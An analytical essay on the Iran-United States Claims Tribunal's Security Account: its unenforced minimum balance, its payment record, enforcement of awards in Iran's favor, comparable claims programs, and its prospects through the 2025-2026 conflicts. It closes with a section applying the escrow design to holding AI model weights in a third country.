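National courts can enforce the Tribunal's decisions, but they usually do so by taking money from the loser and giving it to the winner. Here a court would have had to make Iran move its own money into another account that Iran owned. Mosk hoped that Bank Markazi would want to protect its reputation in the financial markets, but eight years of default suggest that this incentive was weak.

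### Terms that would have given the floor a consequence

The drafters specified who would report a shortfall and who would fill it, but not what would happen if it went unfilled. They could have addressed this in several ways without giving the Tribunal enforcement powers.

The simplest remedy would have been to let the Depositary move interest into the Security Account whenever the balance was short, without waiting for Iran. In 1982 the Tribunal allowed the interest to be used for replenishment, but left the decision to Iran. An automatic transfer would have avoided the delay of several months in 1986. It would have achieved much less after 1992. In September 1998 the Interest Account held $26.2 million, against a shortfall of about $392 million.

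A clause redirecting American payments could have closed more of the gap. The Accords could have required any sum the United States owed Iran to go into the Security Account from the day of the Depositary's notice until the balance was back at the floor. The United States proposed this in Case A28, but as a treaty term it would have needed no ruling on the Tribunal's powers and no finding of bad faith. Its effect would have depended on how much the United States owed. The $454 million it returned to Iran in 1987 would have more than filled the gap of November 1992, but in some years it might have owed nothing. The clause should have covered only payments to the Iranian government, since a private Iranian who won an award had no control over the central bank.

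Suspending the Iranian government's own claims would have been a stronger measure. Iran would have had good reason to deposit a few hundred million dollars, most of which it would get back, to pursue a claim for $2 billion. But the suspension would also have tempted the United States to make the deposit difficult, since it had great influence over dollar payments and would have benefited from any delay in Iran's claims. Such a clause would have needed an exception for a debtor that tried to pay and was blocked by the other side.

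A deadline with a financial penalty would have been one of the weakest solutions, because the penalty would only have added to a debt that Iran was already refusing to pay. A deadline alone would still have been useful, since it would have set the date on which one of the other consequences began.

The drafters could also have held back more of Iran's money at the start. In August 1981 Iran received about $1.038 billion as soon as the transfer reached the Depositary. If the Depositary had kept $250 million of that as a reserve, it could have restored the floor in November 1992 without asking anyone. Iran would have resisted, since it wanted its money back immediately, and the reserve could have been spent only once.

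Finally, the Accords could have given Iran something to gain by complying. A clause could have let it apply for a lower floor, based on the face value of the pending claims, but only while the balance met the current floor, so Iran would have had to top up the account before applying.

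## Judging whether the account made a difference

By September 2001 American claimants had collected about $2.52 billion from the Security Account, although Iran had left it below its required minimum for almost nine years. Iran might have paid its awards even without the account, so this total does not show how much difference the account made. Debts on both sides that were not secured by a fund are better evidence.

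### The payment record

President Bush (2001) told Congress in *6-Month Periodic Report on the National Emergency Regarding Iran* that the Depositary had paid $2,515,743,535.71 to successful American claimants by 30 September 2001. The Tribunal had issued 599 awards by then, most in favor of Americans.

| Date | Awards of all kinds | Paid to American claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1998 | 588 | $2,501,515,655.22 |
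| 31 March 2001 | 598 | $2,515,743,535.71 |
| 30 September 2001 | 599 | $2,515,743,535.71 |
| January 2016 | More than 600 | More than $2.5 billion |

Many of these awards recorded settlements. The Tribunal's website, *Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, lists 272 awards on agreed terms and 310 final awards.

The number of claims is less certain. Secretary of State John Kerry said in January 2016 that the Tribunal had resolved all of the roughly 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years (United States Institute of Peace, *US-Iran Financial Settlement Controversy*, 2016). Other sources count about 900 fewer private claims, even with both countries' claims included. Kerry may have included claims that Americans filed late or withdrew, some of which the 1990 small-claims settlement covered, but these would explain only part of the gap.

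"Resolved" also includes claims that failed, and successful claimants often won less than they asked for. The account paid out about $213 million between November 1992 and September 2001, or at most 14 cents for each dollar of the claims outstanding at the start. Iran's failure to keep the required minimum balance in the account did not cause this low ratio, because a full account would have paid the same awards.

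There is no sign that any award against Iran went unpaid, and the United States named no unpaid award in Case A28. According to a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post on enforcement (2016), the payment difficulties arose over awards in Iran's favor.

The account also still had money for people who won very late. *A Report on the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (Bush, 2001) says that Aram Sabet and his co-claimants won $6,382,433.70 in November 2000 for business interests that Iran had expropriated. This was nearly 19 years after the deadline for filing private claims. In March 2001 the account still held $93 million.

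### Awards in Iran's favor

Iran could win money from an American company through a counterclaim. If the company refused to pay, Iran had to ask a court, usually in the United States, to enforce the award. American courts applied the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards but lets them refuse on a few grounds, such as that the losing party could not present its case.

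Iran's Ministry of Defense used this route against an American company, Gould Marketing, which the Tribunal had ordered to pay the ministry $3,640,247 and hand over military equipment. *Examination of the Mechanism Governing the Recognition and Enforcement of Awards* (Bababeig and Abbasi, 2024) recounts that the ministry waited three years for payment and then sued in California. The court confirmed the payment but would not order delivery of the equipment while American export restrictions were in force. An appeals court overturned that exception and sent the case back. Gould and Iran then settled, with Gould agreeing to pay a sum of money and deliver the equipment to a warehouse in the United States rather than to Iran.

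In Case A21, Iran asked the Tribunal to make the United States responsible for awards of this kind. It wanted either a fund like the Security Account or a law giving the awards automatic force in American courts. The United States replied that the words "final and binding" in the Accords did not make it answerable for the debts of private companies.

On 4 May 1987 the Tribunal ruled that the United States did not have to pay when an American company defaulted on an award. The Accords provided a fund only for awards against Iran, and the Tribunal did not accept reciprocity as a reason to add another. But each government had to give winners access to an enforcement procedure at least as favorable as the one for other foreign awards. According to Bababeig and Abbasi, the Tribunal added that a government would violate the Accords if using its procedure led to a refusal or an unreasonable delay.

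Fourteen months later the Tribunal issued the award that would test this rule. From 1976 the American company Avco had repaired and replaced helicopter engines for two Iranian state bodies, and it claimed they had not paid many of its invoices. At a conference in May 1985, Avco's lawyer asked whether the Tribunal wanted thousands of pages of invoices or an auditor's certificate that Avco's summaries were accurate. The presiding judge, Nils Mangard of Sweden, said the Tribunal would not be enthusiastic about "kilos and kilos of invoices". Avco hired the accounting firm Arthur Young, which found a discrepancy in only one invoice, for $240.14.

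Mangard had resigned before the hearing in September 1986. The Iranian judge, Parviz Ansari, who had not been at the conference, asked why there were no invoices. Avco's lawyer explained what had happened, and Ansari did not respond. In July 1988 the Tribunal rejected the claims based on the summaries. After the Tribunal also decided the Iranian counterclaims, Avco owed the Iranian side a net $3,513,086.

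Avco did not pay, and a federal court in Connecticut refused to enforce the award in December 1991. The appeals court upheld the refusal in November 1992. Judge Lumbard (1992), in *Iran Aircraft Industries v. Avco Corporation*, wrote for the majority that the Tribunal had misled Avco, "however unwittingly", and so denied it a meaningful chance to present its claim. Judge Cardamone dissented. He did not think Mangard's remarks amounted to a ruling, and he thought Ansari's questions had warned Avco that its evidence might be too thin. He also pointed out that no court seemed to have relied on the majority's ground before to refuse enforcement over arbitrators' failure to consider certain evidence.

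Iran took the matter back to the Tribunal as Case A27. According to Clinton's report to Congress, the Tribunal held on 5 June 1998 that the two court decisions had put the United States in violation of its duty to treat awards as binding. Bababeig and Abbasi explain that, in the Tribunal's view, Avco had lost for failing to prove that Iran owed the money, not for using summaries. A state is responsible for its courts' errors, so the United States itself had to pay. The Tribunal did not decide whether the New York Convention was generally a suitable way to enforce its awards.

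Both rulings are defensible on the evidence question.

An audit can show that invoices exist without showing that the customer owes the money. But Avco had asked what evidence to file and then filed what it was told to.

Interest made the refusal expensive for the United States. In *Concurring Opinion of Koorosh H. Ameli*, the Iranian member Koorosh Ameli (1998) gives the rates as 10 percent until the appeals court's ruling and about 5 percent afterwards. At simple interest, the debt would have grown to about $5.04 million by November 1992 and, if the later interest ran on that whole sum, to about $6.4 million by June 1998. The United States paid Iran after the Tribunal's order of August 1998, and the timing suggests that the payment was for this debt, which would mean Iran waited ten years for the money.

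On 31 May 2001, Avco and the Iranian side signed a settlement, which the Tribunal recorded as its 599th award. The balance of the Security Account was the same to the cent in March and September of that year, so none of the settlement had been paid from it by September.

Small awards were even harder to collect. Iran held 24 awards of legal costs against American parties, averaging $15,000 each. In Case A27 it asked the United States to pay these too, but the Tribunal refused because Iran had not yet tried to enforce them in American courts. The Tribunal also refused to reimburse Iran's legal expenses in the Avco litigation. Ameli agreed with the first refusal but objected that the second made the cost awards worthless, because nobody would spend more than $15,000 on lawyers to collect $15,000. The debtors therefore had "a free ticket not to comply". An American with a $15,000 award against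 Iran would have received it from the account, less a $225 fee.

This is good evidence that a fund makes awards faster and cheaper to collect. It is weaker evidence about whether Iran would have paid without one, because the debtors in these cases were private companies. The American government usually paid Iran, although no security account backed its debts. It returned $454 million in 1987, a week after the Tribunal's order. *Statement of Lisa Grosh* (2016), a State Department lawyer's testimony to Congress, lists later settlements of $7.5 million in 1989, $200 million in 1990 and $278 million in 1991. The four payments total about $940 million.

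The United States paid the 1989 and 1991 settlements from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that lets the Treasury pay legal claims against the government without a new vote in Congress. The government paid the $200 million from a trust fund that already held Iran's money for military purchases. So here too, money was available in advance, although the debtor controlled it.

### Two other claims programs

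Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 and then created a claims commission in The Hague. The commission had no fund to secure its awards. In August 2009 it awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and about $164 million to Eritrea and individual Eritreans. Neither government appears to have paid the other.

The unpaid awards between Eritrea and Ethiopia fit the view that awards between hostile states need security, but they are a weak test of it. The two sums nearly cancelled out, leaving Eritrea owing about $10.5 million. Both countries were also very poor, and each could point to the other's failure to pay. Iran, by contrast, had oil income and owed Americans far more than American companies owed it.

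The United Nations Compensation Commission had a much stronger source of money than the Security Account. The Security Council created it in 1991 to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, or about 15 percent of the amount claimed. By its last payment, in January 2022, it had paid out about 21 times as much as the Security Account had by 2001.

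The money came from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, at first up to 30 percent. While United Nations sanctions were in force, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account that Iraq did not control, and the commission received its share from that account. But little money arrived until Iraq resumed oil exports under United Nations supervision in December 1996, more than five years after the Security Council created the commission.

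Iraq's obligation produced little by itself in those years, even with the Security Council behind it. Once the oil was flowing, the commission no longer had to wait for Iraq to decide to make a deposit. The Security Account, by contrast, had $1 billion available from the first day, but new money arrived only when Iran sent it. A share of oil sales could have kept refilling the account after 1992. Iraq had just lost a war, but Iran was negotiating in 1981 to get its own money back and would hardly have accepted this arrangement.

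### Other reasons Iran might have paid

About $2.61 billion had gone into the account by September 2001. Iran had less control over most of this money than its record of deposits suggests, so its motives matter less for that portion than for the rest.

| Source of the money | Amount | What Iran had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initial deposit | $1 billion | Nothing after August 1981 |
| Transfers of interest | About $912 million | To release money it could not otherwise use |
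| Oil proceeds, settlements and other sources (calculated) | At most about $697 million | To give up money it might have spent elsewhere |

Iran's wish to cooperate therefore mattered most for about 27 percent of the money, which is still a large sum.

Iran's claims against the United States gave it a strong reason to keep the Tribunal working. The largest was Case B1, over the Shah's military purchases. *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (McAsey 2016) puts the purchasing program at $20 billion by 1979. In one part of the case Iran sought $1.4288 billion for items it said it had paid for but not received, and in another it reportedly sought $5 billion for non-delivery. The Tribunal dismissed a $241 million claim over 332 allegedly defective helicopters, but in January 2016 the United States agreed to pay $1.7 billion to settle another part of the case. Grosh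 told Congress that a decision could have cost billions.

Had Iran openly refused to pay awards, the United States might have stopped taking part in these cases. That plausibly explains why Iran cooperated in the 1980s. It does not explain why Iran failed to keep the account at the required minimum, because it still had billions of dollars at stake in 1992. Perhaps Iran judged, correctly, that leaving the account short would not endanger its claims. Refusing to pay an award would have been a more serious step.

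The United States also still held some Iranian property. The trust fund for military purchases had a balance of $400 million, which Iran did not receive until 2016. That was about a sixth of what Americans collected from the Security Account, so it could not have replaced the account. Americans who won awards could also have tried to collect from Iranian property in other countries, since any country's courts may enforce the Tribunal's awards. But they would have had to find property that was not immune and then sue for it. Iran needed ten years to collect $3.5 million that an American company owed it, even though it knew where to find the debtor.

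The effect of reputation is harder to test. A government that sells oil and borrows abroad has reason to want to be known for paying its debts. But if that had been enough to make Iran pay, it should also have paid its other debts under the Accords on time. In Case A29 the United States complained that Iran was late in paying its half of the Tribunal's expenses, which no fund secured. In November 1998 the State Department began sending Iran's share to the Tribunal as part of carrying out the 1996 settlement. By September 2001 it had authorized $9,539,973 for these payments.

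The Tribunal's expenses were tiny compared with the awards, so Iran could have afforded its share, but according to the United States it paid late. It may have cared more about its record on awards than about an administrative bill, or objected to the bill itself. Still, Iran also left the account short in the same years. Replenishing the account and paying the expenses both required it to send new money, while the awards, which did not, continued to be paid.

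Another possibility is that Iran paid because it had agreed to most of the amounts. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Data Investigation of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* (2019) attributes $1.5 billion of Iran's estimated $2 billion in liabilities, or three-quarters, to settlements. The $2 billion is less than the account paid out, perhaps because the estimate leaves out interest. In one case, Murphy Middle East Oil Company received $36 million under a November 1986 settlement, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016).

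A debtor is more likely to pay an amount it has agreed to, but the account probably affected the settlements too. A claimant who knew that the Depositary would pay an award had less reason to take a low offer, and Iran had less to gain from holding out. Without the account, Iran might have settled for smaller sums or not at all, so the settlements are not independent evidence that it would have paid anyway.

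The most direct test would have been an award larger than the account's balance. Iran had pledged to cover such an award, but by September 2001 it had not had to, so it is unknown whether Iran would have paid an award with new money after 1992. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the account made payment quick and nearly automatic while it held enough money, and that Iran's other motives were too weak to make it keep the balance at the required minimum.

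### Assessments from both sides

American officials and former officials mostly judge the Tribunal as a whole. John Bellinger, a former chief lawyer of the State Department, writes in *U.S. Settlement of Iran Claims Tribunal Claim was Prudent* (2016) that it succeeded but has outlived its original purpose. He puts the awards at more than $2.5 billion for American claimants and $1 billion for Iranian ones. His verdict is reasonable for the private claims, but we can't use his totals to separate the effect of the account from that of the Tribunal, because American claimants had both.

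Iranian critics pay more attention to the account itself. Bababeig and Abbasi, two law students in Tehran, call the arrangement commendable because winners can collect without going to court, but they complain that Iran had no equivalent. Iran has made the same complaint for decades. According to the Tribunal, when Iran defended its default in Case A28, it listed the failure to enforce awards made to Iran among the American violations.

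This criticism is also some of the best evidence that the account worked. In Case A21 Iran asked for a similar fund of its own, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought court enforcement was just as good. Bababeig and Abbasi nevertheless conclude that Iran can use the New York Convention to enforce awards in its favor. Legally it can, but the Avco case and the 24 cost awards show that the Convention can be of little use in practice when a company resists or the sum is small.

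The American answer, that the account was part of an exchange, explains why Iran had to post security for a large number of American claims, but not why Iranian winners had to go without any. The Gould, Avco and cost awards came to about $7.5 million before later interest, less than 1 percent of what Iran deposited in 1981. The United States could have put that amount in the same Dutch bank and recovered any payments from the companies that owed them. Iran would then have had one less grievance to cite when it stopped topping up its own account.

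## Keeping the account through hostility and closing it

The Security Account eventually returned to its minimum balance. Treasury Secretary Mnuchin (2020) told Congress in *Periodic Report on the 1979 Iran National Emergency* that it held $500,058,803.01 on 31 March 2020, and that the Interest Account held another $131,166,565.82.

The balance was about $93 million in September 2001, and Iran was still in default when the Tribunal decided Case A33 three years later. Roughly $410 million must have gone in by March 2020, the last of it after that decision. The Interest Account held only $26.2 million in 1998, so it cannot have supplied most of this. The rest was probably either new money from Iran or money that the United States owed Iran and paid into the account. The first would mean that Iran eventually did what the Tribunal had asked, and the second that the two governments eventually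 accepted something like the arrangement the Tribunal had refused to impose in Case A28.

By then the Tribunal had finished every private American claim against Iran. American claimants had collected $2,520,292,845.70 in all, only about $4.5 million more than in September 2001. The account had almost nothing left to pay but still held half a billion dollars in a Dutch bank.

### The certificate that ends the account

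Paragraph 7 returns the money to Iran only once the Tribunal's President certifies to Algeria's central bank that Iran has satisfied all awards against it. The certificate makes sense only if no further award against Iran is expected. The Tribunal took this view in Case A28, where it treated one undecided counterclaim as a reason to keep the account open. Read literally, paragraph 7 requires only that Iran owe nothing on any award on the day of the certificate. Iran would have passed that test on many days in the 1980s, since awards were paid from the account as they came, and the President could have closed the account while thousands of claims were waiting.

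Paragraph 7 does not specify how certain the President must be before certifying. The private claims would eventually run out, but disputes about the Accords have no filing deadline, so the United States could bring one the day after the certificate was issued. If the President had to rule out future disputes, the account could never close while the Tribunal existed. On a more workable reading, the President may certify once no pending claim or counterclaim could still lead to an award against Iran.

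Paragraph 7 also does not specify who may ask for a certificate or how soon the President must answer, and it does not allow Iran to recover part of the money early. Iran must therefore leave the full $500 million in place while even one case remains.

### The counterclaim in Case B1

That case is B1, which Iran filed in 1981 over the Shah's military purchases. As McAsey explained on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog in 2016, it consists of six Iranian claims and an American counterclaim. The Iranian claims cannot draw on the Security Account, because the only payment they could produce is from the United States to Iran.

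The counterclaim is different because it could make Iran the debtor. The United States filed it in 1982, alleging that Iran had broken its contracts by failing to protect classified material and information it received under the arms program.

The Security Account's role depends on whether the counterclaim can produce a payment or only reduce one. Suppose the United States proves $600 million in damage and Iran wins $1 billion on its own claims. The United States deducts its $600 million and pays Iran $400 million, and the Security Account is not involved. Now suppose Iran wins only $200 million. If the counterclaim can only offset what Iran wins, neither side pays. If it can also produce a payment, Iran owes $400 million, and the United States could seek that money from the Security Account.

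Iran wanted the narrower result. At the hearing in September 2003, its agent renewed the pledge to cover any shortfall, but only until the Tribunal either dismissed the counterclaim or accepted jurisdiction over it "to the level of offset or otherwise". A ruling that dismissed the counterclaim or limited it to offset would have given Iran a strong argument for closing the account.

The Tribunal ruled on preliminary objections to the counterclaim on 9 September 2004, the same day it asked Iran to replenish the account. It rejected the United States' argument that its procedural rules formed part of the Claims Settlement Declaration, but held that it should consider them when interpreting the declaration. McAsey's history of the case, written more than eleven years later, records no decision on whether Iran had mishandled any secrets.

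The January 2016 settlement, which McAsey thinks was probably part of Case B1, ended the dispute over the $400 million in Iran's trust fund for military purchases. It required no payment from the Security Account because the money was going to Iran.

The deal did not close the account either. The governments did not release the full terms, so they may have reached a private understanding about the counterclaim. But the account was still open four years later, and *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (Smyth, 2026) describes the deal as a partial settlement. Other parts of B1 were large, such as Iran's claim for more than $1.4 billion over undelivered items.

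The settlement may even have left Iran slightly more exposed. If the Tribunal sets the counterclaim off against everything Iran wins in B1, each Iranian claim the governments settle separately reduces the amount available to offset it. Iran would have done better to insist on ending the counterclaim in the same deal. It could then have asked for its $500 million back, at no cost to the American taxpayer. But the United States would have given up its only secured claim of any size, and might have wanted to pay less for the rest of the deal in return.

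### Why the surplus loan money went back

Iran had recovered surplus money from another account, Dollar Account No. 1, long before, while many claims against Iran were still pending. The New York Fed used that account to repay bank loans after the hostages' release. The account held more than needed, partly because Iran had already repaid some of the foreign banks directly.

From May 1982 the New York Fed only invested the surplus. The balance grew from $399 million at the end of 1983 to $485 million in March 1986, or about 9 percent a year. Iran had asked for the surplus in October 1982, in Case A15(I:G). The United States accepted that Iran should eventually have it. But it argued that no provision required it to send the money, and that the transfer could happen only after Iran had satisfied all claims against it and the two governments had negotiated a new agreement.

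The drafters nearly prevented this dispute. An American draft would have moved any surplus into Dollar Account No. 2, the escrow at the Bank of England for other bank debts, which had its own rule for returning any remaining money. Iran refused to sign the document containing this clause, although both governments later said the clause was not the reason.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986) filled the gap with General Principle A, the American promise at the start of the General Declaration to restore Iran's finances as far as possible. The Tribunal rejected the American argument that this was only a statement of purpose, because the Accords describe the governments' undertakings as based on the principle and express it with the same verb, "will", as the detailed promises that follow. Once the loans were paid, the Accords gave the United States no use for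 the money, and both governments had agreed at the hearing that nobody had meant it to stay where it was indefinitely.

| Account | Opening amount | Who gives the orders | What happens to the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Account No. 1 | $3.667 billion | New York Fed | No rule in the Accords; the Tribunal applied General Principle A |
| Dollar Account No. 2 | $1.418 billion | Algeria's central bank | Goes to Bank Markazi once all disputes are over and paid |
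| Security Account | $1 billion | Algeria's central bank | Goes to Iran once the President has certified |

The Tribunal also considered whether the rule for the other two accounts should apply to Dollar Account No. 1, which would have made Iran wait until the last debt was settled. It saw no reason to apply it. The drafters had written a waiting period only for the other two accounts, which could just as well mean that they wanted none for this one. Dollar Account No. 1 was also under the sole direction of one party's own bank, whereas a neutral bank gave the orders for the other two.

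Iran cannot use this ruling to withdraw money from the Security Account early. General Principle A applies only "within the framework of and pursuant to" the rest of the Accords, and Paragraph 7 sets when the remainder is returned. The money could also still be needed to pay an award on the counterclaim.

The ruling is harder to reconcile with Case A1, in which the Tribunal had dealt with interest on the Security Account four years earlier. The Accords had no rule for that interest either, and General Principle A could have supported sending it to Iran. The Tribunal explained the difference by saying that no general provision had applied to the interest. That distinction is weak, since the promise to restore Iran's finances was just as general in 1982. A better distinction is that interest on the Security Account could still help pay claimants, while most of the surplus in Dollar Account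 No. 1 could not help anyone.

The United States returned most of the surplus in 1987. The last $134,128.56 went to Bank Markazi in February 1992, when no bank was still pursuing a claim, so closing the account took eleven years even though it had one simple purpose.

### Sanctions and terrorism judgments

American sanctions block Bank Markazi's property within American jurisdiction, but Mnuchin told Congress that the rules for the 1981 settlement were distinct from the later regulations on trade with Iran and still helped the United States implement the Accords. The balance he reported dates from almost two years after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and began restoring sanctions, so those sanctions evidently had not emptied the Security Account.

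They could still make it difficult to move money in or out. According to Smyth, the United States delivered the $400 million in 2016 in cash because of its own sanctions. Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* recounts that France, Britain and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions in August 2025. If European law treats the balance as Bank Markazi's property, the Depositary may need a permit to send Iran the remainder, even after the President has certified.

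Terrorism judgments pose a different threat because their holders want to take Iranian money permanently. Since 1996, American law has let victims sue states designated as sponsors of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Justice for United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Act* (2025) notes that courts have awarded billions of dollars against these states, which rarely defend the cases but sometimes appear in court to protect their assets.

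So far the holders have pursued money within reach of American courts. The largest example is about $1.75 billion belonging to Iran's central bank. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the money must go to claimants including families of victims of the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut, according to The Algemeiner's *US Rejects Iran's Legal Claim to Recover $1.75 Billion in Frozen Assets*. WorldECR (2025) describes a smaller case in which two groups of creditors went to court for $9.98 million. The Treasury had blocked the money when an alleged front company for Iran's Revolutionary Guards tried to send it through Wells Fargo in New York.

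None of this money came from the Security Account, which is much harder to reach. The Dutch notes protect it from attachment, and because the Depositary may not invest it in the United States, it should have no deposits there for creditors to attach. Money is more vulnerable in transit, since a dollar deposit from Iran might have to pass through a New York bank, where the Treasury could block it as it blocked the transfer at Wells Fargo. After certification, the remainder would also lose the account's protection and become ordinary Iranian money.

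That could matter in a political settlement. In June 2026 the two governments prepared to sign a nonbinding memorandum after the war that had begun in February. A lawyer for thousands of September 11 victims told Florida Bulldog (2026) that his clients "would be victimized again" if President Donald Trump ignored their judgments. The following month, a coalition of victims demanded to be paid before Iran received any released funds (Kaplan, 2026, *Victims of Iranian-sponsored terror asking Trump to demand restitution*). If the governments agreed to close the Security Account in a peace deal, these victims would have good reason to ask for the remaining money.

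### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and again for about 40 days from 28 February 2026. There is no sign that either government tried to seize the Security Account or instructed its bank to stop cooperating. The arrangement had the advantage of requiring very little from either side in wartime, since no private awards were left to pay and the balance could stay where it was.

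Iran has filed a new case with the Tribunal over the fighting. Iran's Tasnim news agency reported the filing on 12 May 2026, according to Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026). VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court*, citing another Iranian agency, dates the filing to February or March and connects it to the attacks of June 2025. Iran also complains of sanctions and threats of force. It wants the United States to stop interfering in its affairs and pay full compensation.

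*Case A-34*, an analysis by the London barristers' chambers Doughty Street, explains that Iran is relying on Paragraph 1 of the General Declaration, in which the United States pledges that its policy is and will be not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, "directly or indirectly, politically or militarily". Iran used the same paragraph in Case A30, which it filed in 1996 over American sanctions and alleged covert operations. The United States answered then that Paragraph 1 is a political commitment containing no specific obligation, and it will probably argue this again.

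The American argument resembles the one that failed in Case A15(I:G), where the Tribunal gave legal force to a very broad promise. Paragraph 1 is harder for Iran to rely on, because it describes a "policy" and sets no standard for judging one. Even if the Tribunal finds the paragraph binding, the United States can argue that strikes on nuclear facilities concern international security, not Iran's internal affairs. That defense would be weaker for any operation meant to change Iran's government.

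Case A34 cannot directly draw money from the Security Account, since any award would be against the United States. But it may help preserve the account, because Iran is asking for compensation under the Algiers Accords and would weaken its case by abandoning its own obligations under them.

### The position in late 2026

All the Tribunal's remaining cases are between the two governments. Smyth reported in February 2026 that it had heard the largest ones in 2019 and was still deliberating. The value of the pending claims is not public, but he says it is commonly estimated in the tens of billions of dollars. In another case, A15(II:A), the Tribunal ordered the United States in March 2020 to pay Iran about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. Smyth could not tell whether the United States had complied.

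A ruling on the war is a long way off. Doughty Street Chambers points out that the Tribunal takes the intergovernmental cases in order, and Case A30 has been waiting for thirty years. It is unclear whether the Tribunal held any hearings in the second half of 2026. A quicker end would require a deal. In 2023 Charles Brower, a former member of the Tribunal, suggested a single settlement of everything that remained. This could also resolve the American counterclaim and let the President certify.

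The current balance of the Security Account is also uncertain. The $500,058,803.01 figure is more than six years old, and later Treasury reports or the Depositary's own accounts may contain a newer one. The balance has probably not fallen far, because the private claims are finished and an award on the counterclaim would have attracted attention. There is no sign that the President has certified.

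The much larger sums reported in 2026 are unrelated to the Security Account. In November an Iranian judicial official said that Iran's domestic courts, not the Tribunal, had issued more than $290 billion in judgments against the United States, according to Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026). That is about 580 times the account's last known balance. The account could not pay any of it, because it covers only claims against Iran. CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026) reported that the June memorandum also mentioned at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran, but that sum is neither a judgment nor an award.

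American demands are a closer question because they are made against Iran. In August Trump said that the United States would seek compensation for war damage, according to International Business Times' *Iran Is Seeking Compensation From The U.S. Over War Damages* (2026). The Security Account could pay such compensation only under a Tribunal award. The deadline for private and contract claims passed in January 1982, so the United States would have to persuade the Tribunal that Iran's conduct in the war had broken a promise in the Accords. Iran made few promises there, and most concerned the hostages, the arbitration and the account.

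## Holding AI model weights in place of money

Countries that rely on foreign AI models have no equivalent of the Security Account. Most of their businesses and public bodies use the best models over the internet, on computers that the supplier controls, so the supplier can cut them off at any time. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a license to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries got no warning and had no remedy under their contracts, though some access returned within weeks.

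A weight escrow in a third country could soften such a cutoff, but researchers have written little about the idea. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep downloaded models as a fallback. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware for protecting weights could support verifiable commitments about access. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss escrow between states, but as security for a different promise. The right-hand column of the table is therefore an inference from the 1981 design.

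| Role | Security Account | Weight escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor | Iran, through Bank Markazi | The company that owns the model, with its government's consent |
| Beneficiary | Americans with awards against Iran | Foreign governments and users with a promise of access |
| Holder | The Depositary | A custodian in a third country |
| Party that instructs the holder | Algeria's central bank, after notice from the Tribunal's President | A neutral body, or several bodies that each hold part of a key |
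| Floor | $500 million | A maximum age for the deposited model |
| Top-up | Replenishment after a shortfall | Refresh with newer weights |

The depositor is the hardest role to match. Iran owned the money and owed the debts. In a weight escrow, a company would own the weights, but its government might order the cutoff, as happened in June 2026. A contract with the company alone would not bind that government. Sending weights to a foreign holder might also need an export license, so the same government could block a refresh. The government would have to join the arrangement by treaty, much as Iran and the United States made the promises in 1981 and left the details to four banks. The United States has not offered this. According to an article in Lawfare, Washington has not guaranteed its partners uninterrupted access independent of export licensing and policy discretion.

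### What the supplier gives up

Iran could not use its $1 billion while the Depositary held it, but a company that deposits weights keeps its own copy and goes on selling access to the model. Refreshing the deposit costs the company little more than sending a file, so it would not face the expense that may have led Iran to stop topping up the account in 1992.

The main drawback of holding model weights in escrow is the risk of theft. *Certified Safe* (2024) explains that a developer stores a model's weights in essentially a single computer file, and that obtaining this file is equivalent to having trained the model, without the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training. A thief could also remove the safeguards and pass the model on. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage by stealing weights.

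The expected loss from theft of the weights could easily exceed the cost of running the escrow. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the leading training run of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. If an escrow added a 1 percent chance of theft each year, the expected loss would be $11 million a year, about six times what the Dutch Depositary charged. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and training cost understates the loss because it leaves out lost sales and the loss of the company's lead over its competitors.

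Releasing the weights would not punish the company much, because it keeps its own copy. When the Depositary paid an award, Iran lost the money. If the holder released the weights, the company would lose control over one copy and a customer it had already cut off. Escrowed weights can therefore replace the access a customer has lost, but they give the company only a weak reason to keep its promise.

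Losing control of model weights still matters because nobody can restore that control. A developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, update the safeguards and shut it down. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer loses these powers over any copy that someone else has downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can modify and redistribute such a copy without the developer's knowledge. A mistaken award cost Iran only the amount awarded. If a holder released weights by mistake, the beneficiary could promise to delete them, but nobody could prove that no copy remained.

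### Why a holder cannot release part of a model

NCR's $250,000 award took 0.025 percent of the original Security Account and left the rest for other claimants. A holder cannot release a model in proportion to an award. The beneficiary could not use a quarter of the weights, because the model needs nearly all of them to work.

Holding model weights in escrow makes it difficult to respond proportionately to a partial breach. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a foreign supplier can restrict or degrade its service as well as end it. If a supplier halved the use it had promised, handing over the whole model would give the beneficiary much more than it lost, but doing nothing would leave it without the other half.

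One advantage of indivisibility is that a second country could receive the same weights as the first without reducing anyone's share, whereas a large award left less in the Security Account for other claimants.

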